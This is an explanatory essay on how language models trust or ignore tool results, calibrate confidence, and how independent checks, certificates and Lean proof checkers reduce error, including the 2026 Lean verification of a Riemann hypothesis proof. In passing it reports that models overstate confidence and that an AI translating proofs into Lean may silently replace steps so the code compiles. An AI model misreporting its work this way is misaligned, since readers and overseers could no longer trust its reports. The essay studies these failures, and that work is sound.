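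If models accept wrong tool results only because they have weighed the base rates, they should also choose well when told those rates. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested this with 324 invented scenarios about working with an unreliable partner. Each scenario gave the rules for the partner's performance and the consequences of relying on its work, checking it or taking over, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62.3%, so at least one model can do this kind of reasoning very well.

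Sonnet paid for a check in 29 of the 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worth the price. In one of them, six of the seven models, including Sonnet, paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Yet in the search experiment, Sonnet adopted 59.3% of the wrong results. The scenarios concern partners rather than tools, and they explicitly offer a check, which a search result does not. Sonnet's acceptance of wrong search results is therefore hard to attribute to a careful estimate of how often searches are right.

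## Ignoring a right result, or giving it too much weight

A model can give a bad answer even when its tool returns the right result. Suppose an interpreter correctly calculates that the population of an invented country of 12 million people will double in 46.6 years at 1.5% a year. A model that had already worked out 66.7 years might ignore the result and report its own figure. Or it might report 46.6 years and promise that the country will have 24 million people by then. That gives the result too much weight, because the calculation assumes steady growth and provides no evidence that growth will be steady. The model might also overstate its confidence by saying it is 99% sure when it gets such questions right 80% of the time.

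An ignored result is easy to detect by comparing the answer with the tool's output. A reader has to follow the argument to see whether the model has read too much into a result. Misstated confidence becomes apparent only across many answers.

### Right results that models disregard

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, describe a model that was asked for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model worked out 18, then wrote a program to check, which returned 17. It redid the calculation by hand, got 18 again, and concluded that the manual calculation "was correct after all". But 18 can't be the minimum, because the curve passes through (4, −1), where the squared distance is 16 + 1 = 17.

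To see how common this is, Xu and colleagues had a language model audit more than 32,000 cases from four 7-billion-parameter models, which other teams had trained by reinforcement learning to combine reasoning with Python. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the interpreter's output. In over half of these conflicts, the model's final answer followed its own reasoning. Cases of "Tool Ignored", in which the tool was right and the final answer was wrong, made up at least 15% of the errors for every model on every set of problems.

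Some of those cases may not involve distrust. The auditing model had the reference answer and had to judge whether the code's result was correct, but for this count it wasn't instructed to say why the final answer differed. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) found that even when models were given the verified result of a calculation and asked to finish the problem, some failed to fit it into their reasoning and others made new mistakes.

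The order of events probably matters too. In the example of the curve, the model had its answer before it ran any code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a large Qwen3 reasoning model that likewise used Python to check its conclusions rather than to solve the problem. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which agents in a simulated household neglected what they had just observed. Measurements of the agents' internal states suggested that they formed a strong, wrong belief right after acting, which the observation then barely changed. Because the researchers selected cases where this neglect had occurred, the results illustrate a possible mechanism but don't show how often it operates.

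### Using the model's confidence in its code

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, depends on how confidently the model wrote its program. Software watches the model's output and pauses it when the interpreter's result is due. For each token of the program, it takes the probability that the model gave to its most likely choice. It then combines these n probabilities into a geometric mean:

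C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A few low values pull a geometric mean down further than an ordinary average. If a program has 50 tokens, 48 with a probability of 0.99 and two with 0.5, the geometric mean C is 0.963. If a third token also has a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.99, C falls to 0.950.

If C is at least 0.96, the software inserts a first-person sentence into the model's reasoning, expressing great confidence in the code and concluding that the result should be believed. If C is lower, the inserted sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or changing the approach. The model then continues from there. In the example, the model would be told to trust the program with two doubtful tokens and to reconsider the one with three.

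Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points for eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest gain was for a 32-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy rose from 61.7% to 69.2%. For the four 7-billion-parameter models in the main test, much of the gain came from one set, Minerva, where accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points. Their average gain on the other four sets was 2 to 4 points.

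Telling a model to trust its tools would not have worked as well. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold low enough that the model trusted every result, accuracy fell significantly. Any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98 worked about equally well. The method's weakness is that a model can confidently write the wrong program. For example, a program that wrongly divides 1 by 0.015 to get a doubling time is short and ordinary, so it may well score above 0.96.

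### A numerical search is not a proof

The next example comes from Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*. Four numbers a, b, c and d are zero or greater and add up to 4. What is the smallest possible value of

S = a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4)?

A program can try many combinations and keep the lowest value. In steps of 0.8, it tries 56 combinations and finds a minimum of about 0.690. In steps of 0.1, it tries 12,341 and finds 0.6667, at a = b = 2 and c = d = 0. The finer search supports the claim that the minimum is 2/3. But the coarser search missed that value because it never tried 2, and the finer search doesn't rule out a lower value between its steps.

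A short argument does rule it out. For any b that is zero or greater, 1/(b³ + 4) is at least 1/4 − b/12, because the difference between them has the same sign as b(b + 1)(b − 2)², which is never negative. Applying this to all four fractions gives

S ≥ (a + b + c + d)/4 − (ab + bc + cd + da)/12 = 1 − (a + c)(b + d)/12.

Since a + c and b + d add up to 4, their product is at most 4, so S is at least 1 − 4/12 = 2/3. This proves the bound for every combination, including those no program has tested.

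Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe a model with a code interpreter that tried several patterns and random samples, found no value below 2/3, and declared 2/3 the global minimum. They call this tool-induced myopia, in which access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. They contrast it with a solution written without code, but that solution, as printed, considers only the symmetric critical point inside the region, so it isn't a complete proof either.

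### Measuring reasoning with and without code

To measure the effect, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged Python useful but not sufficient. They used about 1,000 of these to test seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without a code interpreter. GPT-5 judged whether the final answers were right. For the right ones, it also compared each model's two solutions and counted the steps of a reference solution that they left out. A separate model, trained to spot faulty steps, scored the reasoning.

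| Average of the seven models | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 37.6% | 43.3% |
| Comparisons won | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Reference steps missing | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Step-by-step score | 76.7% | 71.1% |

The models therefore got more answers right with code, but on average gave somewhat weaker arguments for them. For Claude Opus 4, which used code on 99.8% of the problems, two measures gave conflicting results that the averages don't show. GPT-5 chose Claude Opus 4's solutions with code over those without it 58.6% of the time, but their step-by-step score was 57.8% with code and 77.9% without. A solution can also lack steps from the reference solution because it takes another valid route.

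GPT-4.1-mini used code on only 16.4% of problems, but it won just 41.4% of the comparisons when it had the interpreter. If it had lost every comparison in which it used code and split the rest evenly, it would still have won about 42%. The calls themselves therefore can't explain the whole gap below 50%, unless it used code much more often on the problems it got right.

Solutions with more tool calls tended to score worse, but harder problems may both need more calls and be harder to argue properly. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. That figure is weak evidence of how common the fault is in ordinary use, because they chose solutions their measures had already flagged.

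Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints raised the share of comparisons it won from 45.6% to 52.7%, but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training on pairs of good and tool-dependent solutions did better on both measures, with 58.2% of comparisons won and 27.6% accuracy. How much this matters depends on the request. Someone who needs only the number 2/3 loses little if a search found it, but someone who asked for a proof hasn't received one.

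### Stated confidence with search and with code

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested whether tools make a model overconfident. They ran a small Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights without a tool, with instructions to use one, and after reinforcement learning with one. The tool was web search for factual questions and Python for maths. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so lower is better.

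| Questions | No tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (code) | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a faulty program often crashes, whereas a search nearly always returns something, which the model mistakes for support. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the tool or the task caused the difference, since the model never used search for maths or code for factual questions. Even with code, the model was still badly overconfident, at 87% sure of its wrong answers.

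The measure also leaves out the right answers. If confidence drops equally for right and wrong answers, it becomes no better at telling them apart. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found this in one comparison, and also found that agents judged their chances of success less accurately after attempting a task than before. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence. All three gave figures above the agents' success rates, though the figures still helped to rank answers. A model's internal states may be a better guide to whether it has succeeded. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that these states predicted success far more reliably than the text an agent wrote.

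Training can improve stated confidence, but a poorly designed reward can also lower accuracy. One reward that Xuan and colleagues tried gave right and wrong answers the same score, zero, when the model stated no confidence in them. On Natural Questions, the average gap between the small model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 52.8 to 9.1 points, but accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. The model became better calibrated largely by giving wrong answers and stating no confidence in them. Their own reward always scores a right answer at least one point higher than a wrong one. It reduced the gap only to 30.3 points, but accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%.

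### When memory and tool disagree

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) compares seven models' answers from memory alone with their answers using only tools, on the same maths, science and general knowledge questions. The two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83.2% for a small Llama model that Groq had tuned for tool use. The seven rates average 39.9%, although the paper's text gives the average as 49.8%. Some conflicts would have occurred without tools, because a model can give different answers on two attempts from memory.

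When GPT-4o's tool-based answer conflicted with its answer from memory, the tool-based answer was the only right one 2.7 times as often as the answer from memory. For Groq's model, the answer from memory was the only right one about 32 times as often as the tool-based answer. Ignoring the tool was therefore a good policy for that model, presumably because it used tools so badly.

Cheng and colleagues then gave each model both of its answers and asked it to resolve the conflict. By their definitions, GPT-4o did little better than chance, wrongly choosing memory in 41.9% of the cases where only the tool was right and the tool in 41.7% of the cases where only memory was right. The three smallest or weakest models almost never wrongly chose the tool, but they wrongly chose memory in 16% to 51% of cases. These figures need some caution because the paper elsewhere describes them as shares of all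 outputs.

### Why some studies find too much trust and others too little

A model that accepts tool results at the same rate whether they are right or wrong will accept some wrong results and reject some right ones. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors by asking models 542 factual questions without a tool, then giving them a right or a wrong tool result for the same questions.

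Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters deferred to wrong tool results far more often than they ignored right ones. They followed a right result in 86.0% to 93.1% of the cases where their own answer had been wrong, but kept their own right answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of the cases where the tool was wrong. The Qwen2.5 model followed 91.8% of the right results and abandoned 93.5% of its own right answers, so its behaviour hardly depended on which source was right.

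The other studies differ from this one, and from each other, in several ways at once:

| Study | Models | Task | Altered results? | Cases counted | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7 billion weights, trained to reason with code | Multi-step maths | No | Wrong answers | Sided with own reasoning in over half of conflicts |
| Cheng and colleagues | Seven, from small models to GPT-4o | Maths, science, general knowledge | No | Conflicts with one right source | Large models erred about equally both ways |
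| Varlamov and colleagues | Four, 7 to 9 billion weights | Short factual questions | Right and wrong results supplied | All, sorted by which source was right | Mostly followed the tool |
| Yang and colleagues | 14 general models | Search, summaries, single-step sums | Yes | All cases with a wrong result | Often adopted wrong results |
| Wang and Vemuri | Qwen2.5, up to 7 billion weights | Classifying papers | No | All | Largest model agreed with the tool about 98% of the time |

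Counting only wrong answers can make a trusting model look stubborn. Suppose a model follows its tool in 80% of conflicts, whoever is right, and meets 100 conflicts:

| Who is right | Conflicts | Wrong after following the tool | Wrong after keeping own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 80 | 0 | 16 |
| Model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Neither | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The model gives 34 wrong answers and sides with itself in 18 of them, or 53%. Models could therefore side with themselves in over half of the conflicts behind their wrong answers and still strongly prefer the tool in general. Xu and colleagues also counted conflicts among right answers, but their text gives no figures for these, so it is unclear how much of their finding this explains. It doesn't account for the cases they found in which a right result was lost.

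Models can trust tools too much even when researchers have not tampered with the results. Wang and Vemuri found near-total agreement with an unaltered tool, and the models in *MemToC* deferred to right and wrong results alike. The type or size of the model does not explain the difference between the studies either. The four models in the audit by Xu and colleagues all came from Qwen2.5-7B, and close relatives of that model deferred heavily in the other two studies. Size did matter within Wang and Vemuri's study, where average agreement with the tool rose from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion weights to 98% for one with 7 billion.

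Instructions probably explain part of the difference. Wang and Vemuri told their agents to consult tools before answering, while one of the models that Xu and colleagues audited was told it could believe the code's result or not. Varlamov and colleagues found that warning a Llama model about unreliable tools made it keep its own right answers 13 points more often, but follow right tool results 7 points less often. Yang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they asked six models to compare search results with what the models already knew. The models adopted wrong results less often (67.6%, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy with right results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

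Training is another likely cause, since it can change how readily a model defers to its tools. After Varlamov and colleagues trained a Mistral model on examples of both right and wrong results, it kept 53.4% of its right answers, up from 10.9%, but followed only 57.9% of right results, down from 86.0%. The same training improved a Gemma model on both measures. Reinforcement learning may also have made the models in *When to Trust Tools?* trust their own programs less, but nobody has run the same audit on those models before and after that training.

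The task could matter just as much. In Yang and colleagues' tests on single-step sums, six models almost never disregarded a right result from the interpreter. In a long maths problem, a model often reaches its own answer before it runs any code, and it has more reason to doubt that its program answers the right question. None of these studies varied whether the model solved the problem before or after running code while keeping the model and the problems the same. A study could do this by having one model solve each problem before running code, then run code first in a fresh attempt, and by counting every answer, right or wrong.

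## Checks that lower the risk

Residual risk is the chance that the reported answer is still wrong after a model has used its tools and made its checks. Suppose a model often has to look up a country's population and growth rate and calculate the doubling time. To invent some figures, it chooses a suitable tool 99% of the time, formulates the call correctly 95% of the time and reads the result correctly 99% of the time. The stored data is right 98% of the time, and execution and reporting each succeed 99.99% of the time. If the steps fail independently of one another, they all succeed with probability

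0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.912

so about 8.8% of answers are wrong. Raising the formulation rate to 99% would bring this down to 4.9%. Perfect data would bring it down only to 6.9%, and a perfect executor would save about one answer in 11,000.

The steps probably don't fail independently, because a confusing question makes several of them harder at once, but that hardly matters for this calculation. If any failure spoils the answer, the risk is between 5%, the failure rate of the weakest step, and 9.02%, the sum of all the failure rates. Independence matters much more when a model adds checks. Two checks that each miss 5% of errors will together miss 0.25% if they fail independently, but 5% if they always miss the same errors.

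A check can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If a check corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 2% of the right ones, the residual risk falls from 8.8% to 6.2%. If it spoils 5%, the risk rises to 9.0%, and the model would do better without the check.

### Prompts, labels and further training

Yang and colleagues, who tampered with the results that tools returned, also tested three instructions meant to help models resist the wrong ones. They added one instruction at a time to the prompts of six models. The "Compare" instruction was to weigh each result against what the model already knew and the limits of the task. The "Verify" instruction was to make further tool calls when a result conflicted with something. The "Disclose" instruction was to report any conflict and explain the basis of the answer.

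| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code interpreter | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

(Each cell gives the percentage of right answers when the tool was right, then the percentage of wrong results that the models adopted.)

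With search, "compare" also lowered accuracy when the results were right. Even if every rejected error led to a right answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only where more than about 30% of search results are wrong. "Verify" did not lower accuracy on right results, so it is worth adding wherever the extra calls are practical. But models given this instruction still adopted 70% of wrong search results and 30% of wrong numbers from the interpreter.

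Kraishan inserted faults into multi-step tasks and found that a prompt line asking the agent to check each result did not improve detection. The test used only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, and it measured whether agents noticed a problem, not whether the wrong value reached the final answer. The two Qwen models often noted a conflict but still reported the interpreter's wrong number, so a prompt may affect what a model does after noticing a conflict more than whether it notices one. "Verify" also specifies an action, calling a tool again, whereas a request to check each result leaves the method open. Neither study tested these explanations, and Kraishan notes that a short disclaimer did improve detection in Sun and colleagues' broken-calculator experiments.

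Reliability labels had a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues labelled incorrect search results as "High" or "Low" reliability and told the models to consider the labels. Models adopted 75.4% of these results with no label, 74.9% with the High label and 70.3% with the Low label. All six models adopted fewer results under Low than under High, by between 0.9 and 7.4 percentage points. Comparing High with Low isolates the label's effect better than comparing either with no label, because only the labelled prompts told the models to consider labels. For GPT-OSS-20B, adoption fell from 81.4% with no label to 74.6% with the High label, so the instruction seems to have had an effect of its own.

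Numerical labels had less effect. Models adopted 73.7% of results with a stated reliability of 0.95 and 71.5% of those with 0.10, although a result that is right one time in ten deserves almost no trust. They adopted results attributed to Wikipedia and Reddit at almost the same rate (72.4% and 72.0%). Because the team labelled only wrong results, the figures don't show how many correct results a Low label would lead models to reject. A search company would also need good evidence about each result before labelling it.

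Yang and colleagues gave three open models further training on search questions in several ways, with disappointing results. Training on examples of successful answers, including some in which the model resisted wrong results, lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy with right results from 94.5% to 85.6% and raised its adoption of wrong ones from 68.8% to 78.6%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers to the same question, lowered adoption of wrong results in all three models. The largest reduction was 4.7 points, and in that case accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers mostly preserved accuracy but raised adoption of wrong results in two of the three models. Larger training runs might do better.

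The team also tried activation steering. They took the average difference between a model's hidden states after wrong and after right interpreter results, and added a multiple of it to the hidden states as the model wrote. At a low strength, one Qwen model adopted fewer wrong numbers and gave more right answers, without losing accuracy when the interpreter was right. The other two models also adopted fewer wrong numbers but gained little accuracy, because they mostly gave a different wrong answer instead. At the highest strength, all three lost accuracy even when the interpreter was right.

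### A second route to the answer

A second calculation gives the model new evidence, unlike a decision to trust the first result more or less. A model could calculate the doubling time with the formula, then write a loop that adds 1.5% to the population each year. The loop passes 24 million in the 47th year, which agrees with the formula's answer of 46.6 years. If the first program had left out compounding and returned 66.7 years, the loop would have exposed the mistake.

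The loop would not help if the model had turned 1.5% into 0.15 before writing either program. The formula would then give 4.96 years, the loop would stop after five, and the two would agree. This is a common-mode error, a single mistake that makes two supposedly independent checks fail together.

Engineers once hoped to avoid such errors by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output, a method called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the method's assumption that the programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student worked alone from the same specification, which earlier use had cleared of ambiguities.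 Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of these. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

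Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three languages, and 21 of the programs failed the acceptance test. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the number of inputs on which several programs failed with the number that independent failures would produce:

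| Programs | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

(All figures are per million inputs.)

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but in two of the three languages the number of joint failures was about 70 times the expected number. The observed counts are nearly identical across the languages, so the same few hundred inputs may well have caused the failures each time. Evidently, changing the language or the vendor doesn't guarantee that programs will make different mistakes.

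A second program can still be very useful. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a student's program failed on about 702 inputs on average, while two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. Comparing two programs would therefore have revealed at least 98% of one program's errors. If failures had been independent, the two would have failed together on only about 0.4 inputs, so the actual number of shared failures was about 36 times higher.

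Two programs from one conversation with a model are likely to do worse than the students' programs, because the model may write both from a single reading of the question, whereas each student read the specification separately. It is better to give the original question to a different model, or at least to start a new conversation, and to withhold the first program and its answer. Running the same program again on another processor guards only against hardware faults.

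### Answers that carry their own evidence

Some answers are easy to check even if nobody trusts the program that produced them. If a tool returns 83 and 97 as factors of 8051, multiplying them confirms the answer, however the tool found them. The multiplication doesn't prove that 83 and 97 are prime, but dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7 does, because every division leaves a remainder.

A certifying algorithm returns its answer together with a certificate, which is extra information that lets a simpler program confirm the answer. Suppose a model asks for the largest number that divides both 8051 and 8633, and the tool returns 97. Two divisions confirm that 97 divides both numbers, but not that it is the largest number that does. A certifying version of the algorithm would also return the multipliers 14 and −15, because

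14 × 8633 − 15 × 8051 = 97.

Any number that divides both 8633 and 8051 must divide the left-hand side, so it must also divide 97, which means no common divisor can be larger than 97. Finding the multipliers takes a short calculation with many chances for error, but checking them takes two multiplications and a subtraction.

As with the doubling time, the check must use the numbers in the user's question. If the model copied 8051 as 8015, the tool would correctly return the factors 5, 7 and 229, and only comparing their product with the number in the question would expose the error. A certificate can therefore catch mistakes in formulation as well as execution, provided the model has interpreted the user's request correctly.

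Some answers have no short proof that can be checked. A list of roads and distances confirms that a route of 300 kilometres exists, but showing that it is the shortest requires an argument that covers every alternative. Facts about the world are even harder to check. Calculation can't confirm that a country has 12 million people, and a link to a census shows where the figure came from but doesn't prove that the census counted everyone.

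### The Lean check of the Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof is the strongest kind of certificate because it covers every step from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks each step against fixed rules. A model can search for a proof by any method, even one that produces many bad guesses, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

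The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. It holds that, apart from the negative even numbers, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read in a day. By the next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

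The volunteers asked whether the formal statement was right, whether the files compiled, whether they proved that statement, and whether the proof was valid. The statement comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors. To make sure the library didn't prove something else under the same name, the volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

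Another check covered the axioms, the assumptions a proof may use without proving them. Anyone can "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in Lean with one line by adding it as an axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the axioms behind the theorem, which are only Lean's three standard ones. They state that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from anything non-empty, and that objects linked by a relation become equal when grouped by it.

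The volunteers also exported the proof to a data file that contains no code to run, so nothing malicious in the source could interfere with the programs that checked it. These are the main checkers:

| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's own checker | Accepted the proof |
| nanoda | Independent checker in Rust | Accepted it in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Close relative of the official kernel | Accepted every file, five of them after a higher limit on steps |
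| con-leche | Checker with a formal proof that it is sound | Accepted it in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Translation of con-leche into Rust | Accepted it |

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo reran the compilation, the axiom check, the official kernel and nanoda on Alpöge's published files. All four finished without errors.

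According to Sutherland's log, the versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean at the time stopped without a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported that kind of definition. The error was explicit, so nobody mistook it for a rejection or an acceptance.

### Flaws in proof checkers

Proof checkers are programs, and researchers found several bugs in them in 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that one always reaches 1 by repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda both accepted the disproof, although it was wrong.

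De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. An invalid expression hidden there could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug let this expression through. Its developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, but Kumar's copy was out of date.

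Two different bugs happened to coincide in this case. But lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. This is a common-mode error of the kind Knight and Leveson found, so acceptance by the kernel and lean4lean is weaker evidence than acceptance by the kernel and nanoda.

Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed. He would rather keep kernels very small, though he admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Two days later, de Moura reported evidence against this objection when he wrote that an OpenAI system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes show that the two programs have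 many different faults, but because they came from a deliberate search for bugs, they don't show how often a second checker would catch an error that the kernel missed in an ordinary proof.

The software around a kernel can also have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes one in how Lean cut pieces out of text, which made a nonsensical proof appear to pass although the kernel's rules were not at fault. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's files. A clean compilation alone would have been poor evidence, so the exported file and the checker written in Rust were worth the extra work.

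Lean's developers responded to the bugs by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that this checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. It therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one or the software that runs con-leche is faulty. con-ron, which is compiled with Rust, reduces the remaining risk because the Rust and Lean compilers are unlikely to share a bug.

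This protection is partly circular because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. Claude wrote con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and also worked on the Riemann hypothesis. This should not create another common-mode risk, because con-leche's guarantee depends on a proof that other software has checked, not on Claude's reliability. Another checker, nanoda, which someone else wrote before con-leche existed, also accepted Alpöge's proof. A false proof would pass only if it exploited suitable bugs in all of these checkers at once. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

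The axioms are easier to trust. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result that translates ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's. Translating back requires set theory with extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Someone who accepts those assumptions has little reason to worry about Lean's logic in particular.

### What the theorem actually says

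No checker can confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

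That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the resulting statement. A true statement weaker than the intended one does more damage, because a model can prove it and every checker will rightly accept the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the code proves only one of the conjecture's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that Lean had checked it could easily have assumed that it did.

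A correct formal theorem can also come with a faulty written proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the accompanying written proof. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds as soon as the code compiles, so it may silently repair or replace a step. This possible mismatch is a good reason not to cite the Lean code as confirmation of the written argument, but it doesn't weaken the theorem if the formal statement is right.

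The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case. Its statement takes two lines on top of definitions in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported formalising it long before Alpöge released his proof, so nobody could have adapted the statement to suit the proof. Other theorems need far more new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Xena estimated that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means, and had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the most exotic groups. In Xena's view, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof does make a false statement very unlikely, but it would also have succeeded if an error in the definitions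 had made the theorem easier.
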